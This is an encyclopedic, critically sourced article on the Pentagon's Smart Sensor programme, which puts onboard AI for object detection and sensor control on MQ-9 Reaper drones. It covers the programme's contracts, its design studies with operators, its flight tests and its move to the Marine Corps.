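# Smart Sensor: the Pentagon's AI surveillance system for the MQ-9 Reaper drone

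## Why the Pentagon wanted drones that process their own video, 2018 to 2020

Smart Sensor is a US Defense Department project to put computers and software on a drone so it can detect objects, steer its own sensors and report what it finds with little or no help from a remote crew. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the Pentagon's AI office from 2018 to 2022, began the project with the Air Force and chose the MQ-9 Reaper for it. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) inherited the work in 2022, and the Marine Corps has since planned to field it. Most of the public information comes from Pentagon officials and from General Atomics, the Reaper's builder and the project's main contractor, and both have an interest in describing the work favourably.

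### The Reaper and its video

The MQ-9 is a large propeller-driven aircraft with no one on board. It can stay over an area for many hours and carry missiles and bombs as well as sensors. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026), an Air Force fact sheet, lists infrared sensors, a daylight television camera, a second camera that amplifies faint light, and lasers for measuring range and marking targets. The crew normally runs the whole mission from the continental United States over long-distance communication links. Airman Magazine's *Airframe* gives the crew as a pilot and a sensor operator. The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet* (2020) ranks strikes as the aircraft's first priority and intelligence as its second, but both jobs depend on watching the ground.

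Like the crew, intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the drone's footage, as part of what the military calls ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), the work of collecting and interpreting information about an area or a target. There is far more footage than they can review. SRC, a non-profit company in Syracuse, New York, that makes computers for drones, described the problem in a 2018 white paper that The War Zone quoted at length. If the drone stores its data on board, nobody can use it until the aircraft lands. If it transmits the data in flight, large files take up power and bandwidth, clog the link and arrive late. Even when all the data arrives, analysts cannot review all of it.

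The JAIC gave much the same account as SRC, whose description deserves some caution because it was selling a remedy. Lt. Cmdr. Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesman, told Defense Daily in November 2020 that getting enough bandwidth for surveillance aircraft was "often a major operational constraint". Abrahamson gave the example of a camera pointed at empty desert. A conventional drone still sends that video to the ground, but a drone with Smart Sensor would transmit images only when something was in the frame.

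The link can also fail altogether because of bad weather or enemy jamming. When this happens, the Reaper can fly itself to a preprogrammed area and stay there until the crew regains control (Bentley, 2022, *361st Expeditionary Attack Squadron MQ-9 Reaper Fact Sheet*). But the crew can no longer point the cameras or see through them, and whatever they were following may be gone by the time the link returns.

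The two problems call for different amounts of automation. Congestion requires only onboard processing, which means analysing sensor data on the aircraft instead of sending it raw to the ground. The crew can still fly the drone and aim its cameras while software filters what it sends down. If the link breaks, software has to decide where the cameras look and, if the target moves far enough, steer the aircraft to follow it. Under sensor autonomy, software decides where the sensors look and what the drone reports, while people fly the aircraft. Under platform autonomy, software also directs the aircraft's flight.

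The military uses a separate set of terms for human involvement. A human is in the loop if a person must approve each action, on the loop if a person supervises and can intervene, and out of the loop if no person takes part while the system runs. The terms are clearest when applied to one function at a time. A Reaper could have a human out of the loop for pointing its camera but in the loop for firing a missile, a difference that would be lost if the whole drone were simply called "autonomous".

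### The JAIC turns to warfighting

The JAIC grew out of Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon effort to lighten analysts' workload by having AI examine drone video. Google worked on Maven until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees objected. According to an insider's account published by the Modern War Institute, the JAIC began as a signed memo with no people, money or premises, and Maven became the basis for its work. Maven showed that software could do some of the watching, and Smart Sensor would move that software from the ground to the aircraft.

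The JAIC's first projects had less to do with combat, and included predicting when aircraft engines would need repair and mapping fires and floods. In the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020), issued that February, the JAIC said it would begin a "joint warfighting" initiative during fiscal 2020 to make operations faster and more precise. The methods it listed included "the autonomous application of systems, sensors, and targeting solutions".

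That phrase shows the JAIC's interest in autonomous sensors and is the closest its budget pages from early 2020 come to Smart Sensor. The pages do not name Smart Sensor or disclose a drone project. Most of the warfighting passage is about a software platform to merge operational and intelligence data for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and forces of all the services. The pages give no separate figure for sensor work. They list $183.8 million for the JAIC as a whole in fiscal 2020 and a request for $132.1 million in fiscal 2021.

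Money and attention moved towards combat during that year. In May the JAIC gave the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton a five-year order for battlefield AI worth up to $800 million, its largest award to that point (Defense Daily, 2020). In July the acting director, Nand Mulchandani, described a pivot from predictive maintenance to joint warfighting. Mulchandani said an unnamed flagship project would involve human operators and full human control (C4ISRNET, 2020), and described the AI of the day as "cognitive assistance" for people with too much information. That description fits software that discards footage of empty desert better than software that keeps a drone on its target after the crew has lost contact.

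### The Agile Condor pod

The hardware for onboard processing came from the Air Force Research Laboratory and predated the JAIC. Called Agile Condor, it is a computer in a pod that hangs beneath an aircraft. *Agile Condor* (Barnell and Raymond, 2015), a set of slides from the laboratory, describes a drone that loses GPS and communications. The pod runs navigation and target-recognition software, and the drone uses the results to avoid a threat and continue its mission. The slides claim that the pod would improve situational awareness and reduce communication when a human is in the loop, and would let the aircraft continue surveillance and survive unexpected threats when no human is. Both arguments that the JAIC later made for Smart Sensor had appeared in these slides five years earlier.

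Electricity was the main engineering limit. In July 2015 the laboratory flew an embedded computer in Utah that could perform 18 trillion calculations a second but drew 1,400 watts. For the pod, it planned to cut the draw to about 400 watts by accepting less computing, between 5 and 10 trillion calculations a second. SRC built the pod and delivered the first one in September 2016, according to Shephard Media's *USAF lab gets first Agile Condor pod* (2016).

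The Air Force had already tested the pod in flight when General Atomics announced a flight with it in 2020, though The War Zone could not determine this at the time. Stokes, Raymond and colleagues (2018), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) and Machine Learning Demonstrated in Flight Using Agile Condor*, reported flights between June and August 2017 and again in May 2018. On those flights the pod ran two machine-learning methods side by side on the same data so that the researchers could compare them immediately. It processed still images, video and radar data.

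The remaining step was to put the pod on a Reaper. General Atomics took on that job in September 2019 and had ten months to complete it. According to the company's statement in ASDNews' *GA-ASI To Demonstrate Agile Condor Capability for USAF* (2019), the aim was an MQ-9 that could survey a large area, identify "pre-defined targets of interest" by itself and transmit their locations. "Pre-defined" means that people choose beforehand what kinds of object the software looks for.

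The flight took place at the company's training centre in Grand Forks, North Dakota. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020), a press release of 3 September, says the pod's software detects, identifies and tracks targets using the Reaper's video and infrared camera and its Lynx radar. The radar forms images of the ground through cloud or darkness. SRC (2021) described what was probably the same test, in which the pod analysed gigabytes of radar and video data on an MQ-9 as they came in.

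General Atomics called the flight a success and "proof positive" that the pod could accurately shorten the time between seeing something and acting on it. The release establishes that the pod works on a Reaper in flight, but it contains nothing an outsider could use to check the claim of accuracy. It gives no date for the flight and no count of the objects that the software found, missed or misidentified. It also does not say whether anyone cut the link to see how the aircraft performed, although the laboratory had designed the pod for that situation. Accuracy matters because if a drone sends down only what its software selects as interesting, analysts cannot notice what the software overlooked.

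### What Smart Sensor had to do with the flight

The press release does not mention the JAIC or Smart Sensor. The connection became public a week later, on 10 September 2020, when Mulchandani and two colleagues briefed reporters at the Pentagon. Mulchandani said the JAIC was working with its partners on detecting objects in video, "on the algorithmic side but also on the deployment and testing side". In *JAIC Smart Sensor plays key role in USAF advanced ISR pod prototype*, Munoz identified those partners as the Air Force Research Laboratory and General Atomics, and interpreted the Grand Forks flight as a demonstration of the partnership.

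That may be right, but Mulchandani's quoted words do not show whose algorithms were on the aircraft. The pod belonged to the laboratory's programme. SRC had built it, General Atomics had fitted it to the Reaper, and it had been running machine learning in the air since 2017, before the JAIC existed. The JAIC helped with software and testing, but neither it nor General Atomics disclosed how much of that work was in use on the aircraft by the time of the flight. The safest reading is that the Grand Forks flight tested Agile Condor, and that Smart Sensor was a partner in the pod's further development.

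Col. Brad Boyd, the Army officer who led the JAIC's warfighting work, said at the same briefing that Smart Sensor was working with both Project Maven and the Air Force to develop the pod. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon's JAIC Says It's Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020) quotes Boyd as saying that the pod would enable "essentially autonomous sensing, autonomous tracking of whatever you want in the battlefield, theoretically". Boyd compared the radio link between a Reaper and its ground station to a tether. If the link broke, the pod would help the drone keep its sensors on the same targets until the crew regained contact.

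In the terms above, Boyd was describing sensor autonomy with the human out of the loop while the link was down. He said the capability was still in development. Aviation Today (2020) reported from the briefing that the pod's tests over the next year would be classified and that the JAIC had no unclassified demonstrations scheduled.

The reporters also asked about weapons, and Mulchandani said the department was researching autonomy but not fielding any lethal autonomous weapons. The War Zone noted that the Air Force insisted on keeping a person involved in decisions about how to act on what the pod found, including whether to strike.

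### The $93.3 million contract

Smart Sensor received a large budget of its own that November. SD Québec's *Contract Awards by US Department of Defense* (2020) reproduces the department's notice of 18 November, announcing a $93,293,554 contract for General Atomics to develop and test AI for a "smart sensor prototype unmanned aerial platform". The company was to finish by 2 March 2023. The Army's contracting office at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, handled the award and committed $13 million of Army research funds at the start. The contract's full value was about 70 per cent of what the JAIC had requested for all its work in fiscal 2021, although the contract ran for more than two years.

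The notice records 999 bids, but that figure looks like a placeholder, because so many bids for a specialised drone prototype would be extraordinary. The notice is therefore poor evidence of how much competition there was. Shephard Media's *General Atomics to research smart sensor AI integration with UAVs* relied on the figure when it reported that the company beat 998 rivals.

General Atomics published its own announcement, *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020), on 24 November. It names the JAIC as the customer and says the project aims to demonstrate object-recognition algorithms on an unmanned aircraft and to use onboard AI to control the aircraft's sensors and "direct autonomous flight". The aircraft would be a Reaper with several sensors and the company's own tasking software. So the contract covered at least some autonomous flight as well as onboard processing and sensor control,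 whereas Boyd had talked in September only about keeping the sensors on a target.

Abrahamson was more cautious about autonomous flight. The spokesman told Defense Daily that greater autonomy was the goal "eventually", with AI controlling the sensors and directing "some phases of flight", so that a drone could continue its reconnaissance when the link to its pilot was unreliable. Abrahamson put more modest benefits first. The drone would send processed data instead of raw data, and its messages would be more likely to get through bad weather or jamming.

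Defense Daily also reported that Smart Sensor would support the Advanced Battle Management System, the Air Force's effort to link its sensors, commanders and weapons through a shared network. This gave the Air Force another reason to reduce the amount of data a Reaper transmits. Raw video strains even the single link between a drone and its crew, but a short report of an object and its location can be sent to many users at once. General Atomics had similarly said in September that Agile Condor's onboard processing would reduce the bandwidth a drone needs to share target information with other platforms.

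## How Smart Sensor was designed to work

Smart Sensor was designed to select what to report on board the aircraft and send down a short report instead of raw video. A person sets an objective, and the drone's sensors collect data. Onboard software looks for objects in the data and aims the sensors for a closer look at whatever it finds. The drone then sends down its report. Officials and General Atomics have described these steps piecemeal over several years and have not explained how some of them connect.

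### Setting the objective

For the 2020 contract, General Atomics planned to command the Reaper through Metis, its software for requesting surveillance and sharing the results. Avionics International's *General Atomics Developing Automated Tasking of ISR Platforms with Metis Application* (2020) describes a map on which any pre-approved user, even one outside the drone's crew, can ask a drone for information. General Atomics' product page, *Metis*, compares making a request to ordering a car from Uber.

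Normally Metis passes the request to another General Atomics program, Multi-Mission Control, which lets operators control six drones at once. The crew carries out the task, users follow its progress on the map, and commanders can change or cancel it. Metis speeds up requests between people, but a human crew still does the surveillance.

General Atomics said that Smart Sensor's operators would use Metis to "specify effects-based mission objectives" and would receive automatic notifications. An effects-based objective describes the result a user wants and leaves the method open. For example, a user might ask for a report of any truck leaving a particular compound, without choosing a sensor or saying where to point it. Software would then have to turn the request into radar scans and camera angles. General Atomics has not published how the software does this.

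### Searching with cameras, radar and a receiver

The Reaper's cameras produce the pictures that people find easiest to interpret, but they cover little ground when zoomed in. CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* calls this the "soda straw" restriction. With older drone cameras, an operator could zoom in far enough to read a licence plate but could then see little else.

The Lynx radar can search a much larger area. According to General Atomics' *Lynx Multi-Mode Radar*, a product page, it can compare two images of the same place taken at different times and highlight any changes. Another mode detects moving vehicles and people walking at about one mile per hour. Over water, Lynx can find ships and match them with the identification signals that many vessels broadcast. A 2026 General Atomics brochure with the same title gives maximum ranges of 90 km for radar images of the ground, 50 km for moving targets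 and 300 km for ships. The radar on the 2020 project may have had shorter ranges.

The third sensor General Atomics planned to use was the Reaper Defense Electronic Support System (RDESS), a passive receiver that picks up electronic signals and works out where they come from. It can locate a transmitter outside the cameras' view but cannot detect a target that emits no signals. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Further Expands MQ-9 Mission Capability* (2021) reports the first flights of RDESS by crews from the Air Force's 26th Weapons Squadron. The crews controlled the Reaper and the receiver from the United States while the aircraft flew in Europe. The company said the receiver's range would let a Reaper gather intelligence from friendly or international airspace.

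On the same flights, a digital recorder saved data from the Reaper's camera system for AI development. Object-recognition software needs such recordings because it learns from examples. General Atomics told Avionics International that it trains and tests its models on the ground and then installs them on the aircraft. The software's ability to recognise objects in flight therefore depends heavily on what earlier flights recorded.

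### Taking a closer look

Lynx already automates part of the move from a wide search to a close view. When the radar detects something moving, the operator can select it, and the camera automatically turns to it and zooms in. But the operator still chooses which detections to look at, studies the picture and decides whether to zoom in further.

Lt. Col. Eric Duchene, who leads work on new capabilities for the Marine Corps's Reapers, called this routine a "manual three-ball collect" at a 2025 conference, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025). The crew finds a possible target, gets "progressively" closer to it, refines what it sees and identifies the object. Duchene did not explain the name, but "ball" is a common term for the turret that holds a drone's cameras, so the phrase probably means three successive looks with the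 camera.

At sea, for instance, the radar might pick up an unknown contact. A wide camera view would show that it was a vessel, a closer view would show that it was a fishing boat, and the closest might show its markings or what was on deck. While the camera is zoomed in on the boat, the crew cannot use it to examine anything else. Smart Sensor would go through these views automatically. Duchene expected this to save time and free the operator for more advanced work, such as building a track of the target's movements and sharing it with other forces.

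The Brain is the central software in this process. ExecutiveGov reported in June 2022 that the CDAO had worked on it with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, while General Atomics worked on the framework for platform autonomy.

A Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab poster that the Pentagon cleared for release that same month uses "brain" more broadly, for both the software and the computer it runs on. The brain was meant to fit any unmanned platform with enough room, carrying capacity and electrical power. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024) likewise describes the goal as a "platform-agnostic" system. Power is a constraint even on a Reaper. The 2026 version of Lynx draws 1.4 kilowatts on average, more than three times what the Air Force laboratory had planned for the Agile Condor computer.

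The Brain also has to combine what the different sensors detect. HigherGov's *Marine Group 5 UAS Series*, a commercial summary of a Navy budget request for fiscal 2026, says Smart Sensor provides autonomy for the video and radar sensors and merges their information. A radar return and a warm shape at the same spot are better evidence of a vehicle than either one alone. The electronic receiver's role is less clear, because the summary puts electronic surveillance in a separate pod and does not specify whether a signal picked up there can make the Brain turn the camera.

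Officials also haven't published how the Brain sets priorities. If the radar shows 40 boats, the camera can examine only one at a time, and some may leave before it reaches them. In DefenseScoop's *Marines pursuing AI for sensor autonomy on multi-mission tactical drones*, Lt. Col. Leigh Irwin, then director of the Marine Corps's Reaper programme, suggested that people would tell the system beforehand what mattered to them. Irwin said the software would inform the crew and "not make decisions". That is fair if Irwin meant decisions about what to do with the information, but choosing which boat to examine first is also a decision, and automating the three-ball collect leaves much of that choice to software.

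### What the drone sends back

Descriptions of what Smart Sensor would report after detecting something vary. Arlo Abrahamson, the JAIC spokesman, described sending video only when something was in the frame. Irwin described an alert to the sensor operator. The laboratory's poster goes furthest, describing a drone that can "communicate targeting data to other platforms – autonomously". It does not define targeting data or specify whether a person would check it before another aircraft or ship received it.

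Abrahamson told Defense Daily in 2020 that the project was meant to save bandwidth, get information through jamming or bad weather, and continue reconnaissance when the pilot's link is unreliable. A hypothetical example shows how much bandwidth a detector could save and how much relevant video it could miss. Suppose a Reaper films for 20 hours at 5 megabits a second, producing 45 gigabytes of video. Suppose also that only 2% of the video, or 24 minutes, contains anything relevant, and that the detector catches 90% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The drone would send 21.6 minutes of relevant video and about 11.8 minutes of false alarms, a total of roughly 33 minutes or 1.25 gigabytes, which is about 1/36 of the full recording. Analysts would never see the other 2.4 relevant minutes unless the drone also stored everything and someone went through the recording after it landed.

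Engineers can usually adjust a detector's sensitivity, but reducing missed objects tends to increase false alarms, and vice versa. The first row below shows the case just described. The other two rows assume different settings for the same flight.

| Relevant video caught | Other video wrongly flagged | Total video sent | Data sent | Relevant video missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1% | 33 minutes | 1.25 GB | 2.4 minutes |
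| 99% | 10% | 141 minutes | 5.3 GB | 14 seconds |
| 70% | 0.1% | 18 minutes | 0.67 GB | 7.2 minutes |

The more sensitive setting misses almost nothing, but more than four-fifths of the video it sends is irrelevant. An analyst would still have much less to watch than the full flight. False alarms also make up a larger share of the video sent when relevant events are rarer. If only 0.2% of the flight mattered, the detector in the first row would still send about 12 minutes of false alarms and just over two minutes of useful video.

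The missed minutes might not be spread evenly through the flight, either. A detector that fails on one kind of vehicle could miss all the footage of that vehicle and perform well on everything else. The calculation also assumes that the camera filmed the relevant events. If the software ignores a radar contact and never turns the camera towards it, there is no close-up video to recover later.

Jamming is a harder problem than congestion. If interference cut the link to 100 kilobits a second, the 1.25 gigabytes of selected video would take nearly 28 hours to send, longer than the flight. The drone would have to send short text messages or still images instead, with a 200-kilobyte picture taking 16 seconds. A still with a location may be enough for a crew to know that a truck has appeared, but it gives an analyst much less to check than a video clip would. If the link failed completely, the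 drone could not send any reports until it was restored.

### Designing the system with its users

Between late 2021 and mid-2022, the Smart Sensor team asked drone crews and intelligence analysts what they would want from such a system. This work, described in the poster by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab, concerned the Brain Evidence Autonomy Management Interface, the screens for managing the Brain and seeing its evidence. The poster does not mention Metis, so it is unclear how the interface and Metis would have worked together.

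The project set itself five challenges:

1. Keep surveillance missions going when communications are limited or an enemy is disrupting them.
2. Give the AI and its human users a shared understanding of the situation, both during a mission and afterwards.
3. Make analysis of several sensors faster and more accurate, even though the system is becoming more complex.
4. Cut processing time while improving the accuracy and precision of the analysis.
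5. Make the AI explainable and worthy of trust, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop.

The first challenge is the original reason for onboard autonomy. Most of the others concern how people make sense of what the software finds. Meeting one challenge can make another harder, because explanations take time to read and a crew that checks each result carefully will lose some of the speed that automation was supposed to provide.

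The team held four rounds of engagement with a total of 83 participants, assuming nobody took part twice. Some belonged to units that handle processing, exploitation and dissemination, the military's term for turning raw sensor data into intelligence and passing it on.

| Place or organisation | Participants | Who took part | What the team wanted to learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March Air Force Base | 17 | Pilots, sensor operators, a mission intelligence coordinator and squadron intelligence staff | Who would use the system, what they needed, and what they thought of the design concept |
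| Processing organisations of the combatant commands | 11 | Staff of those organisations | What information reports should contain |
| Marine Corps Base Camp Lejeune | 22 | Analysts of imagery, targeting and combined intelligence sources | How work proceeds through a mission, how far users trust different levels of automation, and what they thought of the wireframe |
| Langley and Holloman Air Force Bases | 33 | Video screeners, imagery analysts, supervisors, pilots and sensor operators | How the different users' work fits together, and what they thought of the prototype |

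In November 2021 the team worked on the design of the intelligence report an operator would receive. By February 2022 it had a wireframe, a simple outline of the screens, and in June an interactive mock-up. Alongside interviews and surveys, the team used goal-directed task analysis. In this method, designers start with what each person is trying to achieve, then work out the decisions that person must make and the information each decision requires.

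The team found that users' trust and comfort depended on the task and on how much of it the machine did. It identified tasks that users wanted to keep doing by hand and the level of automation they preferred for the rest. This fits better with a system that automates some steps and leaves others to the crew than with one that has a single switch between manual and autonomous. The poster does not list the tasks, so it is unclear whether operators were happy to hand over the three-ball collect, or whether they wanted to make the final identification themselves.

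The other findings concern what should appear on the screen. Pilots, sensor operators and analysts need different information, so the team recommended role-based access, in which a person's job determines what they can see and do. It also studied which findings users could act on, how to group them, and how the machine could explain its decisions well enough for operators to trust them. To guard against misplaced trust, the team worked out design features to help people notice the machine's mistakes, and ways for them to step in and save the mission.

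The poster also proposes letting users with special permission retrain the algorithms quickly on the aircraft's own computer. Duchene told the conference in 2025 of a similar hope that an operator might eventually be able to fix a failing algorithm and reload it during a flight. That could help when a target changes its appearance, but retraining a model to recognise one thing can make it worse at recognising another, and a crew would have little chance to check for this in mid-flight.

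These findings are useful for deciding what to build, but they are weak evidence of how people would behave with the finished system, because participants gave feedback only on a concept, a wireframe and a prototype. People who trust a proposed feature may stop trusting it after a night of false alarms, or may trust it too much after weeks without an obvious mistake. According to the poster, user feedback drove the design "given statistical significance", but the poster includes no statistical tests or survey scores.

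### The competency measure

The poster's most specific idea is a number that shows how competent the machine is at a given task. Object-recognition software normally attaches a confidence score to each result, such as a 90% probability that an object is a truck. The score reflects patterns the model learned in training, and it can be high even for an object or setting unlike anything in the training data, so the operator can't tell from the score alone whether the model was trained on similar cases.

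The competency measure would start with the usual confidence score and then account for how the software had been trained for the task. For example, the software might report a truck in the desert and a fishing boat in fog, both with 90% confidence. If its training included thousands of desert trucks but only a few boats in fog, its competency should be lower for the boat, and the operator would know to check the boat first.

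The poster gives no formula, and the result would depend heavily on which one the team chose. The formula could count training examples, use accuracy in earlier tests, or measure how closely a new scene resembles the training data. If a model were trained on images of 10,000 boats, all in clear weather, counting examples would make it look highly competent at finding boats in fog, while comparing the scenes would not.

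A competency rating could also help with objects that the software misses, which get no confidence score because they are never detected. If the crew knew before a flight that the software was poorly trained for boats in fog, they could search foggy areas of the sea by hand. It is unknown whether the measure would be reliable enough for this. The poster contains no performance results for the competency measure or for the Brain's ability to find and identify objects.

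## Flight tests, a Pacific deployment and the move to the Marine Corps, 2021 to 2026

The main public accounts of Smart Sensor in flight after the 2020 contract cover a series of test flights in spring 2022 and a demonstration in the Pacific in 2023. The people responsible called both successful, but their statements contain no measurements. Budget books, contract notices and Marine Corps briefings give more detail about the program's funding and schedule, and show that the intended user changed from the Air Force to the Marines.

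### The plan to hand Smart Sensor to the Air Force

In May 2021 the JAIC set out its plans for Smart Sensor in the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Budget Estimates* (2021). During fiscal 2022 (October 2021 to September 2022), it intended to reach full onboard processing and navigation and to pass the project to an acquisition office for special operations aircraft and the Air Force office that manages the MQ-9. The plan for Smart Sensor does not mention the Marine Corps.

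The word "navigation" suggests the JAIC still wanted the system to have some control of the aircraft as well as the sensors. The schedule was ambitious, because General Atomics had until March 2023, five months after the fiscal year ended, to finish its contract.

The JAIC's budget entry has no separate figure for Smart Sensor. The Pentagon requested a total of $196.7 million for the JAIC in fiscal 2022, about 43% more than the $137.1 million in the JAIC's main research line in fiscal 2021. Only $10.0 million of the 2022 request was in that line, because the Pentagon had moved most of the money to a new budget category for software, where it requested the other $186.6 million.

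The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2023 Budget Estimates* (2022) changed the layout again, keeping the JAIC's entry under its original heading but dropping the separate software entry. Anyone who followed only one entry across these years could mistake a change in bookkeeping for a change in support for the JAIC's projects, including Smart Sensor.

No Smart Sensor flight in 2021 is documented, though one may have taken place without a public announcement. The 2021 budget book mentions none, but it came out in May, too early to record a flight in the summer or autumn. The Pentagon had also already said that tests of the Agile Condor pod over the next year would be classified.

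### The test flights of April and May 2022

The CDAO and the Air Force flew Smart Sensor on an unmanned aircraft between April and May 2022, according to Wash100's *CDAO, Air Force Test AI-Enabled 'Smart Sensor' Autonomous Tech on UAS*. ExecutiveGov reported the same thing in nearly the same words. Both trade reports rely on a CDAO statement, so they are not independent sources.

Lt. Gen. Michael Groen, who had directed the JAIC, said the team managed to "successfully complete most of their technical objectives". "Most" implies that the team missed at least one, but he didn't specify in that remark how many or which. The objectives may also have differed greatly in importance. For example, keeping the computer running for a whole flight and following a boat after the radio link failed would each count as one objective, but only the second would show that Smart Sensor could do what the JAIC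 had promised in 2020.

Engineers use developmental flights like these to find out whether an unfinished system works as intended, and operational tests to find out whether ordinary crews can use the system under realistic conditions. Smart Sensor's designers were still working on the part crews would use that spring, and their interactive mock-up of the operators' screens was not ready until June. The flights probably taught them more about the hardware and software than about how crews would use them.

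The Air Force was still closely involved at this stage. The CDAO poster on the operator study lists the Air Force Research Laboratory and the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which buys and upgrades the service's aircraft, as partners. In August 2022 Lt. Cmdr. Joseph Geeseman, the Smart Sensor programme manager in the CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Division, was due to speak for an hour to a committee studying how the Air Force should test AI. The meeting's agenda, the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems under Operational Conditions* (2022), does not include the content of the talk.

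### Ninety days in the Indo-Pacific

General Atomics said in its May 2024 contract announcement that it had supported a 90-day deployment for US Indo-Pacific Command in 2023, and that Smart Sensor "was successfully demonstrated in a Maritime Operational Environment".

That sentence is the whole account, and it omits the location, the number of flights and the number of ships the system found. It also does not specify whether Smart Sensor ran throughout the 90 days or only on a few of them, or whether military crews or company engineers operated it. The word "demonstrated" could describe either a single well-prepared flight or three months of routine surveillance.

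The sea is a good place to test such a system because many ships broadcast their identity and position. A test team could compare the software's reports with those broadcasts and count the errors. This would be less useful for the vessels a navy may care about most, those that switch off their transmitters or send false information.

The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of ships. If the software examined 30 vessels and identified every one correctly, the test still could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a true error rate of nearly 10%. Ruling out an error rate above 1% would take about 300 vessels without a mistake. Both figures assume that the vessels and conditions in the test resemble those the drone will meet later. Without a count, "successfully" could mean anything from a handful of easy identifications to strong evidence of reliability.

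It is also unclear who paid for the demonstration. General Atomics was due to finish its first contract on 2 March 2023 and did not receive the next one until the end of April 2024. An extension of the first contract may have covered the deployment, or the military may have funded it separately.

### The second contract and its 999 bids

The Army awarded General Atomics the new contract on behalf of the CDAO on 30 April 2024. Defense Daily (2024) published the notice, which gives a value of $94,808,020 and an expected completion date of 31 March 2026. Together, the two Smart Sensor contracts had an announced value of about $188 million.

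Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract like this one, the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and pays an agreed fee on top. Such contracts are common in research, where costs are hard to predict, and they leave most of the risk of an overrun with the government. The Army committed only $2 million at the start, about 2% of the total, compared with $13 million, or 14%, at the start of the 2020 contract. The Pentagon often funds research in instalments, so a small first commitment does not show that the project was in trouble. But it does mean that $94.8 million was the expected total, not the amount spent.

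The notice still calls Smart Sensor a prototype. The JAIC had planned to hand the system over by September 2022, but three and a half years after the first contract, the CDAO was paying for more research, development and testing.

Darren Moe, who directs automation and AI work at General Atomics, said in the company's announcement that it had won against "a pool of almost 1,000 bidders". This matches the contract notice, which records 999 bids, but the notice for the 2020 contract also recorded 999. Two competitions more than three years apart are unlikely to have attracted exactly the same number of bids.

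The rules for the federal contract database offer a better explanation. The data dictionary from GSA (2025), the agency that runs the database, allows three digits for the number of offers, so the highest possible entry is 999. Officials are supposed to enter the actual number, and the dictionary does not define 999 as a code for missing data. But GovTribe's *Number of offers received attribute*, a documentation page from a commercial contract-data firm, states that 999 "is not a real number of offers" and means that the source did not record one.

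Another possibility is that Smart Sensor's contract came from a broad agency announcement, an open invitation for research proposals that can span many subjects. For such contracts, officials enter the number of proposals received under the whole announcement, according to a Pentagon reporting guide, *PGI 204.606 Reporting data*. The figure could then include hundreds of proposals that had nothing to do with drones, and any total above 999 would not fit in the field.

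The figure is more likely a placeholder, given the repeated number and GovTribe's documentation. Either way, it is not evidence that almost 1,000 companies competed to build Smart Sensor. The real number of competitors is unknown and could have been very small.

### The Marine Corps takes an interest

By 2024 the Marine Corps was working with the CDAO to put sensor autonomy on its Reapers. Lt. Col. Irwin, the Reaper programme's director, described the plan to DefenseScoop at that year's Modern Day Marine conference. Irwin did not explain why the Marines were pursuing a system the JAIC had intended for the Air Force and special operations forces.

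The system suits the Marines' plans for the Reaper, which are mainly to relay communications, conduct electronic warfare and track ships in the Indo-Pacific, the region of the 2023 deployment. Their Reaper can fly for up to 27 hours, and its radar and cameras will mostly be scanning open water. Software that alerts the crew when something important appears would be more useful there than over a busy city, where something is always moving.

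Staffing was another reason. Irwin said that an unmanned aircraft needs almost as many Marines to fly it as a crewed one, and sometimes more. If sensor operators worked eight-hour shifts, a 27-hour flight would need four of them. The Marines also wanted ground stations that could control more than one aircraft. That plan depends on reliable alerts, because an operator with several drones cannot watch every screen continuously.

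Irwin put sensor autonomy first. Platform autonomy was "on the wish list", but Irwin considered it too far off for the programme. This was much narrower than the JAIC's aims, since the 2020 contract had included autonomous flight and the 2021 budget plan had included navigation. Marine crews would still have to fly the aircraft to keep a moving ship within range.

### Conflicting dates

Irwin also said that the work would probably take longer than expected "because AI is hard". The Marines were buying their Reapers in increments. The second was due to reach initial operational capability in about 2026, meaning that a first unit would have enough equipment and training to start using it. Irwin did not expect the AI tools to be ready by then and guessed that they would take "a couple or a few years" more. Officials hoped to have them before the end of the decade.

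A year later, Lt. Col. Duchene gave a much earlier date, telling the 2025 conference that Smart Sensor would arrive in the last quarter of that year with an electronic warfare pod called SkyTower II, DefenseScoop reported. Rosenberg, in *NAVAIR adding to USMC MQ-9A capabilities with new pods, detect-and-avoid system*, dates the talk to 29 April and notes that the Navy was still testing the pod.

| Date of statement | Source of the plan | Expected timing |
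| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2021 | JAIC budget plan | Handover to the Air Force and special operations during fiscal 2022 |
| 2024 | Irwin, Marine Corps | A couple or a few years after 2026, and hopefully before 2030 |
| April 2025 | Duchene, Marine Corps | Release with SkyTower II in the last quarter of 2025 |

Duchene's date is at least two years earlier than Irwin's guess. The project may have moved faster than Irwin expected, but the two officers may also have meant different things. Irwin meant when the tools would be ready for use, while Duchene spoke of a "release", which could mean delivering a first version for testing.

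The progress of SkyTower II supports this second explanation. A Navy test squadron in Maryland first loaded the pod onto a Reaper on 25 February 2025 and switched it on for initial checks, according to Naval Aviation News' *Marine Corps MQ-9 Reapers Enhanced with Advanced Payload Upgrade* (2025). In August the Navy expected the pod to reach initial operational capability in 2026. So at least half of Duchene's package was not due to be ready for a unit to use in 2025, even if the Marines received it on time. General Atomics' research contract for the Smart Sensor prototype was also due to run three months into 2026.

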